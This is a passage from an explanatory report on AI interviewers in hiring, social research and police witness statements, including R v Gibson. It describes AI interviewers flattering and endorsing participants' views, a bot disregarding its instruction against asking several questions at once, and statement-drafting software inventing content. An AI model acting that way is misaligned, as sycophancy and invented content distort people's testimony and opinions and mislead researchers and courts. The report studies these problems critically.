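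Applicants then take a half-hour test of English and analytical skills. A recruiter reviews the transcript, the recording and the test results, rates the interview on a three-point scale and decides whether to offer a job, without any scores from the AI.

### The experiment in the Philippines

From March to June 2025, the company received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer-service jobs and randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible ones to three groups. It assigned 40,103 to an interview with Anna AI and 13,557 to an interview with a human recruiter. For the other 13,396, the applicant could choose between the two.

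| Outcome | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| Still employed a month later | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

*Share of all applications assigned to each interviewer.*

These results surprised the company's recruiters, 61% of whom had expected the AI's interviews to be worse. The figures include everyone assigned to the AI, even people who refused to talk to it, so the gains do not come from leaving out applicants who disliked the idea.

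After a month, the AI group had eight more people still employed per thousand applications because more applicants had started work. In both groups, about 82% of those who started were still employed a month later. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports a 6% advantage in retention among people who started work, but that figure applies to everyone who accepted an offer, including those who never turned up.

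In the July 2026 version of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive. This makes it less likely that the higher offer rate came from recruiters lowering their standards.

Of the applicants offered a choice of interviewer, 78% chose the AI. Convenience may explain this as much as trust does, because the AI was available at any hour and applicants wanted quick decisions. The procedure may also have favoured the AI, because Anna AI called applicants who did not choose in time, explained how it worked and asked which interviewer they wanted.

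Applicants ended 5% of the AI's interviews because they did not want to talk to an AI, and another 7% had technical failures. Applicants found the AI less natural than a person, but they were about equally willing to recommend the company to a friend whichever interviewed them. Fewer reported gender discrimination after an AI interview (3.3%, compared with 6.0%), but only 14% of the people invited to take the survey completed it. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, recruiters needed about twice as long to review the AI's interviews, which would use up some of the time saved.

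### Why the AI's interviews may have worked better

Jabarian and Henkel attribute the result to the AI's greater consistency. The experiment involved 131 recruiters, and any difference in how they ran interviews made applicants harder to compare. The AI raised the same topics with everyone but adapted its follow-ups, a combination that the 2026 version calls "controlled variance". Half of its interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters'.

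However, interviewers sometimes have a good reason to cover fewer topics. Recruiters ended about 25% of their interviews early because the applicant did not meet a requirement, such as living close enough to the workplace, and stopping then saved everyone time. The AI ended about 7% of its interviews early for this reason.

The researchers also found that in human interviews, applicants who had more exchanges with the interviewer were more likely to get an offer, while those who often said things like "mm" or asked many questions were less likely to. The AI's interviews had more exchanges and fewer of these interjections and questions. The AI therefore drew out the kind of talk that recruiters reward, which may not predict good work. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a 2026 review of AI recruitment, warns that a fluent interview can reward a communication style unrelated to the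 job. This risk is smaller for call centre workers, whose job is mostly talking, than for accountants.

The experiment changed more than who asked the questions. Recruiters scored the people they had interviewed themselves, but scored the AI's interviewees from a recording and transcript. They gave the AI's interviewees higher interview scores, mostly by rating fewer of them low, but relied less on those scores and more on the language test. Recruiters may judge people more generously from a recording than after spending 15 minutes interviewing them. An employer could test this by having recruiters score recordings of each other's interviews. Among the quarter of applicants who came to a recruitment centre, recruiters also interviewed face to face, while the AI interviewed by phone.

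Offers, starts and retention also don't show whether applicants told the truth. Someone who invents two years of call-centre experience can give a complete, lively interview and stay in the job for a month. The results may not apply to jobs with fewer applicants and less routine interviews, and Jabarian told Chicago Booth that current voice AI probably suits high-volume, structured roles best. After the study, he took an unpaid advisory post at PSG Global Solutions, but he and Henkel had registered the experiment in advance, which limits how freely they could choose what to analyse.

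### How applicants change their answers for an AI

Anna AI asks the questions, but people judge the applicants. Applicants describe themselves differently when they think an AI will judge them, according to *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025). Across 12 studies with 13,342 people, participants stressed their analytical side and played down intuition and feeling. The researchers call this the AI assessment effect.

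In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a college and learned that either an AI or a person would assess how they approached a task. On a seven-point scale, those expecting an AI rated their approach as more analytical (6.00 vs. 5.59) and less intuitive (4.20 vs. 4.82). They also believed more strongly that their assessor valued analytical qualities, which seems to explain much of the difference. Freelancers applying for a real event-planning job showed a similar but smaller shift, although the researchers could not guarantee that the two groups were comparable.

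People also adjust their answers for human assessors, but in another study they adjusted them more for an AI. Participants rated their analytical approach at 5.42 when nobody was assessing them, 5.60 when a person was and 5.85 when an AI was.

That study is also the source of the most quoted figure, that 27% of participants would have been selected only under AI assessment. The researchers supposed that a job required an average analytical score above 6 and counted how many people would have passed only with an AI assessor; no employer selected anyone. Other thresholds gave similar results. But participants answered the two surveys at least four days apart, so some people near the threshold would probably have crossed it anyway. The 27% shows that a small average shift can change who passes a strict threshold, but it doesn't estimate how many hiring decisions AI changes.

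Telling people that an AI would assess the early stages and a human would make the final decision reduced the effect but did not remove it. Anna AI's opening statement might therefore help, but Goergen and colleagues did not test a spoken interview in which the AI only asks the questions. They mention earlier interview experiments by Suen and Hung, in which AI increased or decreased faking depending on the interface and on how people and AI shared the work.

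### Recorded interviews that an AI scores

Many employers use interviews with no interviewer. The applicant reads each question on a screen and records an answer, which a recruiter or an AI scores later. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) tested this format on 3,296 applicants for real technology jobs in the United States, in a field experiment led from Monash University.

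Recorded interviews drove many applicants away. When applicants only had to click a link to confirm their interest, 85% did so. Of those invited to a live video interview with a person, 68% took part, but only 40% of those invited to a recorded interview completed it. Well-qualified people dropped out as well, and women completed recorded interviews about five percentage points less often than men. In a separate survey experiment, people thought recorded interviews were less fair. They also thought employers invited more applicants to them, which would lower each person's chance of getting the job.

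Telling applicants that an AI would score their recording lowered completion by about three percentage points, which could be due to chance, whereas asking for video instead of audio lowered it by six. Completion can also be low when an AI conducts the interview. In *Better Together*, a 2025 study of AI-assisted recruitment, 1,108 of 4,323 applicants completed an AI interview with adaptive follow-up questions.

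Avery and colleagues had both recruiters and a widely used commercial AI tool score 1,019 completed interviews. The tool read only the transcripts, while the recruiters watched or listened to the interviews. Men made up 48% of the AI's top quarter and 63% of the recruiters' top quarter. The AI also ranked more Black and Hispanic applicants highly than the recruiters did. These results do not show which assessor was fairer. Men made up 59% of the people interviewed, so the recruiters' top quarter was closer to the overall gender mix.

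To find out whose scores were more useful, the researchers looked up the applicants on LinkedIn a year later, and concluded that the AI predicted success in the job market substantially better. Applicants whose AI score was one standard deviation higher were about 7 percentage points more likely to have found a new job or role. For the recruiters' scores, the difference was about 4 points. But the AI's scores explained only about 2% of the variation in who found a new job or role, and its advantage over the recruiters on this measure could be due to chance. The AI's advantage was clearer in predicting who had a senior job title, though some applicants may already have had one when they applied. Neither outcome measures how well applicants did their jobs.

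### US disclosure rules

The United States regulates AI in hiring mainly through state and city laws. Recent state laws focus on telling applicants about AI. The table lists the main duties, as described in Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026), the Colorado General Assembly's summary of its 2026 act, JD Supra's *Illinois Adopts AI-in-Employment Regulations*, and DarrowEverett's *Patchwork AI Hiring Laws Create Rising Compliance Risks for Employers* (2026).

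| Place | Applies from | What employers must do |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, video interviews | Already in force | Tell applicants that AI is in use, explain how it works and get their consent first |
| Illinois, hiring decisions generally | 1 January 2026 | Tell applicants when they use AI to make the decision |
| New York City | 5 July 2023 | Notify candidates, get an independent bias audit and publish the results |
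| Colorado | 1 January 2027 | Give notice when the applicant encounters the system, explain its role within 30 days of a rejection, and offer human review on request |
| Connecticut | 1 October 2027 | Say that the applicant is dealing with an automated system, what it is for, what personal data it analyses and how |

California's new privacy regulations, which also cover AI in hiring, take effect on 1 January 2027. They require notice and risk assessments, according to MultiState's *AI Hiring Laws by State See Major Progress This Year* (2026).

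Illinois proposed rules in May 2026 on what its general notice must contain, then withdrew them in June. According to Seyfarth's June 2026 legal update, the duty to give notice still applies, so employers have to work out the wording themselves. Colorado's law covers technology that materially influences a decision. It is unclear whether this includes a system that only asks questions, although a recruiter who decides mainly from the resulting transcript may well be relying on the system. Connecticut's duty applies to systems that interact directly with applicants, which more clearly includes AI interviewers.

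A law may also have little effect if employers ignore it. MultiState reports low compliance with New York City's rules. According to the law firm Nelson Mullins (2026), a state audit in December 2025 found significant gaps in the enforcement of those rules.

### What to tell applicants

These laws give applicants information they need, but it can also change their answers. Applicants who are told only that "AI will assess your interview" have to guess which answers the AI will rate highly, and many will guess analytical ones. Someone applying for a nursing job might then talk about efficiency and leave out how they calmed a frightened patient.

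Disclosure may also affect who applies. *AI-Enabled Job Markets*, a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers, found that about a quarter fewer took part when they learned AI would match them with employers. The drop may have been much larger than in the Monash experiment because matching comes before an interview.

Hiding the AI would not solve the problem, even where the law allowed it. Goergen and colleagues surveyed 1,421 real applicants to a company that had not said who or what was assessing them. Most suspected an algorithm, and those who suspected it more strongly reported adjusting their behaviour slightly more. Applicants who were not told about the AI would still have these suspicions, but would have no chance to object or ask for a person.

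A better approach is to tell applicants more about the assessment. In one of the experiments, participants wrote down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong before describing themselves. They then presented themselves much as people did for a human assessor. But when another version told participants that it was a misjudgement to think algorithms ignore emotion and intuition, they described themselves as less analytical than the human-assessed group did. The wording of a notice can therefore shift how analytical applicants say they are, in either direction. *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior*, by Goergen and colleagues, advises employers to be open about what the AI evaluates.

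Applicants will tailor their answers to whatever the notice lists, but they already tailor them to guesses about what the employer wants, and a clear notice at least gives everyone the same information. Tailoring does less harm if the employer asks for evidence. Anyone can claim to be patient, but inventing a convincing account of a difficult call and then answering three questions about it is harder, and faking patience in a practice call is harder still.

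### Choices for an employer

The script should cover the same job-related topics for everyone, in wording that does not reveal the preferred answer. "Tell me about a time a customer was angry with you" is better than "This job needs patience. Are you a patient person?" The script should first ask about requirements that may rule people out, such as night shifts, so that nobody spends 20 minutes applying for a job they cannot take.

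Follow-up questions are harder to standardise. If the AI asks one applicant how things turned out but doesn't ask another, the first will seem to have achieved more. The employer could require the same basic follow-ups for everyone, such as what the applicant did and what the result was, and let the AI add a question only when an answer is unclear. The AI should not praise answers or suggest better ones. If a call fails, the applicant should get another interview, with a person if they prefer, and the failed call should not count against them.

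On current evidence, the safest way to score interviews is the one used in the Philippines, where people judge the interviews and a separate test provides a check. An AI score could be a useful second opinion, but the Monash results are too weak to justify rejecting people on that score alone. A federal court has also let discrimination claims go ahead in *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about AI screening tools, and Epstein Becker Green warns that tools which score or rank applicants may expose both the vendor and the employer to liability. Whoever does the scoring, the employer should check a sample of factual claims, such as past jobs, to learn how often good interviews contain false ones.

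If an employer lets applicants choose between an AI and a human interviewer, their choice can count against them. In an experiment in the Philippines, applicants who picked the AI had lower test scores on average. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model, based on that experiment, in which weaker applicants lose out once employers treat the choice as a sign of ability. Recruiters should therefore not know which interviewer an applicant chose, and could score transcripts that label AI and human interviewers the same way.

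The notice to applicants should say whether an AI asks the questions, whether an AI scores the answers and who makes the decision, because applicants may otherwise assume that the AI does all three. It should also name the qualities the employer is assessing, in plain words. An employer with many applicants can write two versions of the notice that both meet the legal requirements, assign them at random and compare the two groups' self-descriptions and work test results. If one version makes applicants sound more analytical without improving their test results, the employer should use the other.

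## Interviewing research participants

Research participants have less reason than job applicants to guess what the interviewer wants, because they aren't being considered for a job. But many still try to be agreeable, and the interviewer can lead them. If an AI interviewer nudges thousands of people slightly in the same direction, the researcher gets a precise but wrong result.

Researchers accept this risk because AI lets them interview thousands of people, which they could rarely afford to do before. Most interview studies are small because they normally need trained interviewers. Surveys with fixed answers can also reach thousands of people, but they record only the answers their designers thought of, whereas a conversation can bring out people's own reasons.

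### How an AI-led research interview runs

Most of these interviews are semi-structured. The researcher writes an outline of topics and main questions for everyone, and the model writes follow-up questions based on each person's answers. The system also needs a rule for when to stop asking about a topic. A simple rule is one follow-up per question. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes InterviewBot, a voice system that has an overall time limit and is supposed to move on or try another angle when participants start repeating themselves.

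The largest example is Anthropic Interviewer, built by the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic (2025) describes three stages. Claude first drafts an interview plan from the research goals, and human researchers edit it. Claude then holds a 10- to 15-minute text conversation with each participant. Finally, a researcher and Claude analyse the transcripts together, while a separate AI tool groups them by theme and counts how many people raised each theme.

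Anthropic tested the system on 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs, and asked how they used AI at work. The instructions for drafting the interview plan included the researchers' hypotheses about each group. Including them may help the model choose useful questions, but it carries the same kind of risk as putting the police's theory in an interviewer's case notes.

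In December 2025 Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to join a second study, and 80,508 people in 159 countries did so within a week, in 70 languages. *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 67% of them viewed AI positively. They were all active Claude users, and the interviewer asked about their hopes for AI before their worries, so the figure doesn't estimate public opinion.

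### Comparisons with human interviewers

*AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Aßenmacher and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with student interviewers. Students in a seminar on survey methods discussed politics and democracy with either the model or a classmate who had just received ten minutes of training. Two research assistants then checked every interviewer turn against the interviewing guidelines.

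The AI broke interviewing rules about 72 times per interview, and the students about 64 times. The students accounted for 94% of the failures to restate an answer, and the AI for 88% of the failures to follow up on a surprising or unclear one. The AI also passed judgement more often, usually as encouragement, such as "Your definition of politics is quite insightful". The students more often suggested possible answers.

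People gave the AI longer answers, averaging 52 words compared with 33 for human interviewers, but the research assistants rated these answers as slightly less specific. Participants also found the AI interviews less interesting. The study included only five AI interviews and six human ones, so it is more useful for identifying mistakes than for judging which interviewer is better.

*Conversations at Scale* (Geiecke and Jaravel, 2025) presents an open-source platform for AI interviews. Geiecke and Jaravel asked sociology PhD students from Harvard and the London School of Economics to judge the transcripts. According to an extract in Digital Scholarship's *AI Can Carry out Qualitative Research at Unprecedented Scale*, the students rated the AI's interviews as about as good as those of an average human expert working under the same conditions. Readers of a transcript can judge whether the questions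 were sensible, but not whether the participant was honest or would have given another interviewer the same opinion.

*AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Lang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Felix Chopra and Ingar Haaland in which data from AI interviews helped predict what people did six months later. It also cites research in which expert human interviewers collected richer material than AI did.

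### Comparisons with ordinary surveys

In a 2026 study, Wuttke and colleagues compared an AI interview with a conventional survey. They randomly assigned 1,039 people in Germany to discuss migration with an AI by voice, by text or in whichever way they preferred. Everyone then answered standard survey questions on the same topic.

The interviews revealed differences that did not show up in the survey scores. Supporters of the centre-left SPD and the liberal FDP had fairly similar average views on restricting immigration, at 5.2 and 6.6 on an 11-point scale. But social cohesion made up 19% of what SPD supporters talked about, compared with 9% for FDP supporters.

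Participants rated the AI interview at least as highly as the survey on most points, and a large majority felt it captured their views better. Many still said they would prefer an ordinary survey next time, especially those who had typed their answers. Typing is tiring, and their answers got shorter after about the tenth exchange.

The analysis covers only 571 of the 1,039 people. The researchers lost about a quarter of the records because participants had to copy an identification number by hand. Others, mostly people assigned to voice, dropped out, so the favourable ratings come from people willing and able to finish.

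*Vocal vs. typed responses in AI-Moderated Interviews* (Valli, 2026) compared spoken and typed answers in 252 AI interviews. Spoken answers had 236% more words but covered only 28% more themes. Most participants (55%) said they would rather type, for comfort and privacy.

In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2026) tested smaller additions to a United States web survey about national problems, the economy, news sources and work. They randomly assigned 1,800 people to a standard version or one of two chatbot versions. One chatbot asked for more detail or a more relevant answer. The other sorted each answer into a category and asked the person to confirm it. Each could ask at most one follow-up per question.

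The chatbots drew out more detailed answers, but participants had a slightly worse experience. The chatbots' categories were moderately accurate, but people tended to accept them even when they were wrong. If someone complains about their rent and the chatbot asks whether they mean "the economy", they may say "yes" only to go along with it. A researcher who wants participants to check the coding could show them several categories, along with "none of these", instead of proposing one.

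### The InterviewBot study

Most of these comparisons judge an interviewer by the answers it gets. Zhang and colleagues instead classified all of InterviewBot's output. They wanted to see how an ordinary commercial model behaves with a short set of instructions, so they did little to tune it.

The researchers recruited the 15 participants through their own contacts. All were students at an American research university, and all but one were undergraduates. Each spoke to the bot over Zoom for about 15 to 30 minutes about using AI, its place in their studies and its effect on jobs. The bot took 428 turns across these conversations. A researcher then interviewed each participant for about 20 minutes about the experience.

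| What the bot did in a turn | Turns | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Asked an open question that moved the outline forward | 128 | 29.9% |
| Only acknowledged the answer | 116 | 27.1% |
| Asked two or more questions at once | 66 | 15.4% |
| Something else | 52 | 12.1% |
| Restated what the participant had said | 30 | 7.0% |
| Asked for an example or more detail | 21 | 4.9% |
| Moved to a new topic with a scripted phrase | 15 | 3.5% |

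The bot seldom asked participants to elaborate. Requests for an example or more detail made up 4.9% of its turns. This is a minimum, because the researchers put turns with several questions in a separate category. If all 66 of those turns had also asked for an example or more detail, the share would have been about 20%.

The bot's clearest failure was asking more than one question at a time, which the researchers had told it not to do. Of the 230 turns that contained a question, 28.7% contained more than one, and participants often answered the first and forgot the rest. The bot also interrupted people, left long pauses that made them wonder whether it was still working, and ended one session while the participant was still talking.

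The interview bot often expressed an opinion when acknowledging answers. After one student described ways that consulting firms might use AI, the bot called them great examples and added that AI "could definitely speed up learning processes". It then asked about downsides, and when the student named some, it said they were right about those too. Zhang and colleagues recommend praising someone's effort but not endorsing their view. Praise for effort may be acceptable in a study of opinions, but a witness interview calls for neutral replies.

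Five of the 15 participants said they felt more comfortable or more willing to share because nobody was watching or judging them. A participant who spoke English as a second language liked that the bot never seemed confused. But the lack of a listener also made some people put in less effort. One said, "I just didn't feel the need to delve deeper into all my answers."

The evidence that people elaborated less with the bot comes mostly from their own impressions. The median answer was 18.4 words long with the bot and 18.6 with the researcher, although the two conversations covered different topics and always came in the same order. The bot hardly ever asked people to say more, which may explain shallow answers just as well as the fact that it was a machine. A fair test would have a person and an AI ask the same follow-up questions.

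Participants could tell when the bot only seemed to be listening. They noticed that it kept saying things like "wow, that's interesting", and those who praised its listening cited the moments when it restated their answers. Several compared the session to a job interview, although nobody had mentioned hiring, and one said an AI interview suggests that a company "didn't have time to sit down". Researchers can reduce this suspicion by explaining at the start why an AI is asking the questions and who will read the answers.

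### Tests of newer models

InterviewBot ran on a version of GPT-4o from June 2025, so its percentages are a poor guide to current systems. Nobody appears to have published a similar count for a model released in late 2026.

Newer models have sometimes asked too many follow-up questions. When Wuttke and colleagues tried GPT-5 before their migration study, it lost focus and its follow-ups made the interviews far too long. They went back to GPT-4o, for which they had written and tested their instructions. Grok 4 was similarly persistent in the experiment by Panfilova and colleagues. Researchers who change the model should therefore retest the whole interview, even if the new model is more capable.

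Software can control some of these habits better than instructions do. *Evidence-Traceable Dynamic Interviewer Architecture for Expertise-Adaptive Qualitative Interviews Using Local LLMs* (Adeseye, Isoaho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, tested on 246 people, that compares each draft question with earlier ones and rejects it if it asks for the same thing in different words. The system also estimates how much the participant knows and adjusts the difficulty of its questions. Its estimates matched independently reported levels of expertise 79% of the time.

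Participants found the questions relevant, but adjusting them for each person makes participants harder to compare, just as inconsistent follow-up questions do in job interviews. Researchers who want to compare groups should ask everyone the same main questions and use adjusted ones only as extras.

### Candour on sensitive topics

People often give a human interviewer a more flattering account of their lives. A British survey of working life has used face-to-face interviews since the 1980s, and in 2024 its researchers also ran a version online. *Qui pose la question ?* (Guillaud, 2026), which summarises a Financial Times column by Sarah O'Connor, reports that 14% of people said they were dissatisfied with their jobs in person, compared with 23% online. Some of the gap may reflect differences between the people who answered each version, but Francis Green, one of the researchers, attributes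 such gaps to people giving more positive answers in front of another person.

An AI interviewer falls between a human interviewer and a questionnaire, because no person is present but the software responds to each answer. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people were more willing to disclose things about themselves to virtual interviewers. In the first trials by the British innovation agency Nesta, people gave the AI short, superficial answers, and some used ChatGPT to look for the "right" ones. In later trials, people who distrusted AI still gave brief answers, while others found it less judgemental than a person. Those who could use their own language instead of English gave much richer answers than in face-to-face interviews.

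In Anthropic's first study, a fact-checker told the AI interviewer that they used AI at work and hid this from colleagues, though they might have told a human researcher the same thing if promised anonymity. Participants' descriptions of how they used AI may not have been accurate. In the interviews, 65% described AI mainly as something they worked with, and 35% as something that did tasks for them. In Anthropic's records of how people use Claude, the split was nearly even, at 47% and 49%. The two groups were different people and may have used AI differently, but some participants may also have preferred to present themselves as being in charge.

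A participant's comfort with an interviewer is weak evidence of honesty. Valli's participants said they were about equally willing to open up by voice and by text, but nobody could check what they held back. Researchers could test honesty better by randomly assigning people to an AI interviewer, a human interviewer or a written form, and asking about something that records can confirm, such as whether they voted in the last election. If one group admitted to more embarrassing behaviour, that would be harder to interpret, because people can also exaggerate or joke.

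### Whether the interview changes the opinion

Language models instructed to change people's beliefs can do so, as the conspiracy-theory experiments showed. There is much less evidence about models that are supposed to stay neutral. None of the interview studies above measured how much the conversation itself changed people's opinions.

The migration study came close to testing whether an AI interview changes people's survey answers. All its participants discussed migration with an AI for about ten minutes before answering the survey. If half had taken the survey first, comparing the two groups' average answers would have revealed any shift.

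Participants in that study rated the interviewer as impartial, but people may not notice when an interviewer steers them. None of the students who talked to InterviewBot complained that its endorsements were disruptive, although one noticed a bias. Satisfaction ratings are an even weaker check on impartiality, because people tend to prefer models that agree with them. In Anthropic's first study, 97.6% of participants rated their satisfaction at 5 or more out of 7.

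It can be hard to tell whether a follow-up question uncovered an opinion or helped create it. Many people in the larger Anthropic study first said they wanted AI to make them more productive. When the interviewer asked what that would make possible, some talked about time with their families. Anthropic treats this as the deeper wish. It may be, but the question also implies that there is something behind the first answer, and family is an easy and respectable thing to mention. Researchers should keep both answers and report how many people mentioned family before the follow-up.

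Fixed surveys aren't neutral either, since a list of possible answers can suggest ideas people wouldn't have had on their own. For practical purposes, the AI's influence is best measured against that of the method it replaces.

### When everyone has the same interviewer

Human interviewers differ in tone, patience and choice of follow-ups, so two people who talk to the same interviewer tend to give slightly more similar answers than two people who talk to different ones. Statisticians measure this with ρ (rho), the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between interviewers.

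Suppose each interviewer questions m people, each answer has a variance of σ², and any two answers given to the same interviewer have a correlation of ρ. The covariance of those two answers is then ρσ². Adding up the variances and covariances gives a variance of (σ²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ) for the average of one interviewer's m answers. Without interviewer differences it would be σ²/m, so these differences multiply the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

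If each interviewer questions 50 people and interviewers account for 2% of the variation in answers (ρ = 0.02), the multiplier is 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98. A survey of 10,000 people would then be as precise as one of about 5,050 people without interviewer effects.

With a single AI system, differences between interviewers don't add to this variance. If opinion on a yes-or-no question is evenly split, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in a sample) is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10,000) = 0.005, or half a percentage point. With the 200 human interviewers, it would be 0.7 percentage points.

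If the AI's wording leads an extra 3% of people to say yes, the survey will report about 53% when the true figure is 50%. That error is six standard errors, so the usual 95% margin of about one point either way would almost certainly exclude the true figure. A larger sample would narrow the margin without correcting the error, making the researcher more confident in the wrong answer.

| Interviews | Standard error | Shared bias | Typical total error |
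|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 by 200 people | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 10,000 by one AI system | 0.50 | 3 | 3.04 |
| 40,000 by one AI system | 0.25 | 3 | 3.01 |

*Calculated for an evenly split opinion, in percentage points. The total error is the square root of the squared standard error plus the squared bias.*

The example assumes that the 200 people in the table have no shared bias. Real interviewers can all push answers the same way, as the British figures on job satisfaction suggest. But with a team of human interviewers, the researcher can see differences between them in the data, such as when one interviewer's respondents are unusually cheerful.

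Using one AI system is like having a single person do all 10,000 interviews. With the same ρ of 0.02, a human interviewer's results would typically differ from the average interviewer's by √0.02 × 50, or about 7 points. An AI may be much better than a randomly chosen person, but researchers can't tell whether it is from its 10,000 interviews alone.

The researcher can restore differences between interviewers by randomly assigning participants to different versions of the AI interviewer. For example, a study could use two models and two sets of instructions, giving four versions with 2,500 people each. Comparing the models would still use the whole sample, with 5,000 people per model. The standard error of the difference would be one point, so a 3-point gap between the models would be unlikely to arise by chance. The researcher could then read the transcripts to find the cause of the gap,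 and report the gap alongside the usual margin of error.

This method can't expose a bias that all the versions share. Cheng and colleagues found that all 11 models they tested sided with users more than people did, so switching between two of them might not reveal the effect of sycophancy. Another group of participants should therefore answer the main questions on a plain written form, and if possible another should talk to human interviewers. In a survey repeated every few years, the researcher should also use both the old and new models for one round, because a change in the interviewer could otherwise look like a change in public opinion.

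## Writing up the account and judging it in court

A badly transcribed interview matters far more in a criminal case than in a survey of thousands, because a single witness may provide most of the evidence and many people handling the case rely on a written version of what that witness said. Prosecutors read the statement when deciding whether to charge someone, the witness may reread it before the trial, and lawyers quote it in cross-examination. Software that writes up an interview can therefore change testimony even if every question was faultless.

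### From recording to statement

The policing tasks that Calder and colleagues list include most of the steps between an interview and a finished statement. The table uses the petrol station robbery to show how a language model or speech recognition program could alter an account at each step.

| Step | What can change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing speech | A word goes missing | "I didn't see his hands" becomes "I did see his hands" |
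| Tidying the transcript | Words move to the wrong speaker | The officer's "A dark coat?" appears as the witness's own remark |
| Translating | A vague word becomes a precise one | A word for any sharp tool becomes "knife" |
| Putting events in order | The order of the interview disappears | A detail the witness gave only when asked appears in the first line |
| Drafting the statement | An answer becomes an assertion | "Did he have a knife?" "Yes, maybe" becomes "He was carrying a knife" |
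| Comparing statements | Two accounts seem to agree | The model describes two different garments as "a dark jacket" |

*Invented examples.*

A mistake about who spoke is especially harmful because it hides which details the interviewer introduced. Calder and colleagues describe systems in which a language model corrects a speech recognition transcript, including its speaker labels. These corrections may also replace an odd but true detail with a more ordinary one.

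Models can also list which "points to prove", the facts that prosecutors must establish for a particular offence, a statement has not covered. This could stop an officer from overlooking something important. But if the officer goes back to the witness with the list and asks closed questions, the second statement may fit the offence only because the police asked for the missing parts.

English police officers routinely write witness statements from what a witness has told them, sometimes over the phone, rather than recording it word for word, and lawyers may suggest further topics for a draft to cover. Dolan and Hill (2026), in *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal*, explain that this is proper as long as the statement reflects the witness's own uninfluenced evidence, sticks to facts, and goes to the witness to read and sign. Unlike a model, an officer who drafts a statement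 can come to court and explain where a sentence came from.

The main British test of AI-drafted statements, the pilot in Hertfordshire, gave mixed results. The Open University found that the AI's statements were less readable than the average officer's, and that the software invented some content during the first phase. The software's developers have since been working on a second version. Calder and colleagues add that the evaluation compared statements from different interviews, so it could not show how an officer and the software would write up the same interview.

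### Remembering who wrote what

The usual safeguard is to have the witness read the draft and correct it. In the robbery study by Zhou and colleagues, people struggled to spot plausible additions even on the same day. By the time of a trial, witnesses may also struggle to remember whether a detail came from them or from the software.

Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The AI Memory Gap* with 184 adults in Britain and the United States. Each person worked on eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the sea. Each problem called for five ideas and one sentence about each idea. A chatbot supplied half of the ideas and half of the sentences, so some items came entirely from the person, some entirely from the chatbot, and others from both.

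About a week later, the participants saw their 40 sentences again, along with 20 new ones. For each one they recognised, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea's source |
|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 92.4% |
| Chatbot | Own | 37.7% |
| Own | Chatbot | 64.0% |
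| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% |

*Estimates from the researchers' statistical model. Guessing would give 50%.*

When people had put a chatbot's idea into their own words, they did worse than chance at identifying whose idea it was, claiming it as their own about 62% of the time. They may have remembered the effort of finding the words and mistaken it for having had the idea. A witness who describes a detail from a chatbot in their own words could make a similar mistake.

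People also often made the opposite mistake. They credited AI with about 36% of their own ideas when the chatbot had written the sentence. If a model drafts a truthful witness's statement, the witness might therefore concede in cross-examination that a real memory came from the software.

Participants were slightly better at remembering who had written a sentence (73% correct overall) than who had come up with an idea (66%). They overestimated their accuracy on both. They also said they had worked on about a quarter of the sentences they had never seen. This rose to 39% for unseen sentences about a problem they had worked on, even though Zindulka and colleagues had put an invented name in those sentences to make them distinctive.

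The percentages would probably be different for witnesses. A person who watched a robbery has sights, sounds and fear to remember, whereas these participants had 40 short ideas about problems that may not have mattered to them. They also switched between working alone and using the chatbot, which would make it harder for anyone to remember which ideas came from the chatbot. But the experiment is a good reason not to rely on what a witness says months later about which parts of a statement an AI wrote.

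### *R v Gibson*

In the clearest case of a police officer misusing AI to write a statement, the officer set out to influence a defendant's sentence. The defendant, Jerome Gibson, had pleaded guilty to causing grievous bodily harm, threatening someone with a blade and two offences of damaging property. A judge sentenced him to 44 months in prison after receiving a victim personal statement, in which a victim describes how a crime has affected them.

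Dolan and Hill report that the officer uploaded the transcript of the victim's interview to Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and asked for "the most impactful victim personal statement possible". He told it to focus on the knife offence and meet the test for the higher category of harm, which leads to a longer sentence. He also quoted the sentencing guideline and said the aim was the highest sentence and a statement that would "make a judge or reader weep when reading".

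Gibson asked for permission to appeal against his sentence, partly because of this statement. On 22 September 2026 the Court of Appeal called the officer's conduct "deplorable". It said that no officer should ever prepare any witness statement this way, and that nobody should rely on such a statement in a criminal case.

Gibson still lost on this point. The Court of Appeal found that the statement drew on the victim's interview but read like advocacy, and that the sentencing judge had recognised this. The judge had used only two facts from it, that Gibson wore a balaclava and that the victim feared he meant to kill her. The victim had mentioned both in her interview, so the court was satisfied that Copilot had not invented them and that the statement had not lengthened the sentence.

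That conclusion depended on the interview transcript, without which nobody could have separated what the victim said from what Copilot wrote. Without the officer's instructions, the statement might have passed as unusually eloquent. The victim also lost out, because the judge had good reason to set aside most of a statement meant to represent her.

The ruling's scope is less clear. Dolan and Hill read it as criticizing the officer for corrupting the evidence, with AI only as the tool he used. On that reading, an officer who asked a model only to put an interview in chronological order might not break the rule. But a model can strengthen an account without being told to, just by dropping a "maybe", and this damages the witness's evidence just as much.

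### The pause on AI in court statements

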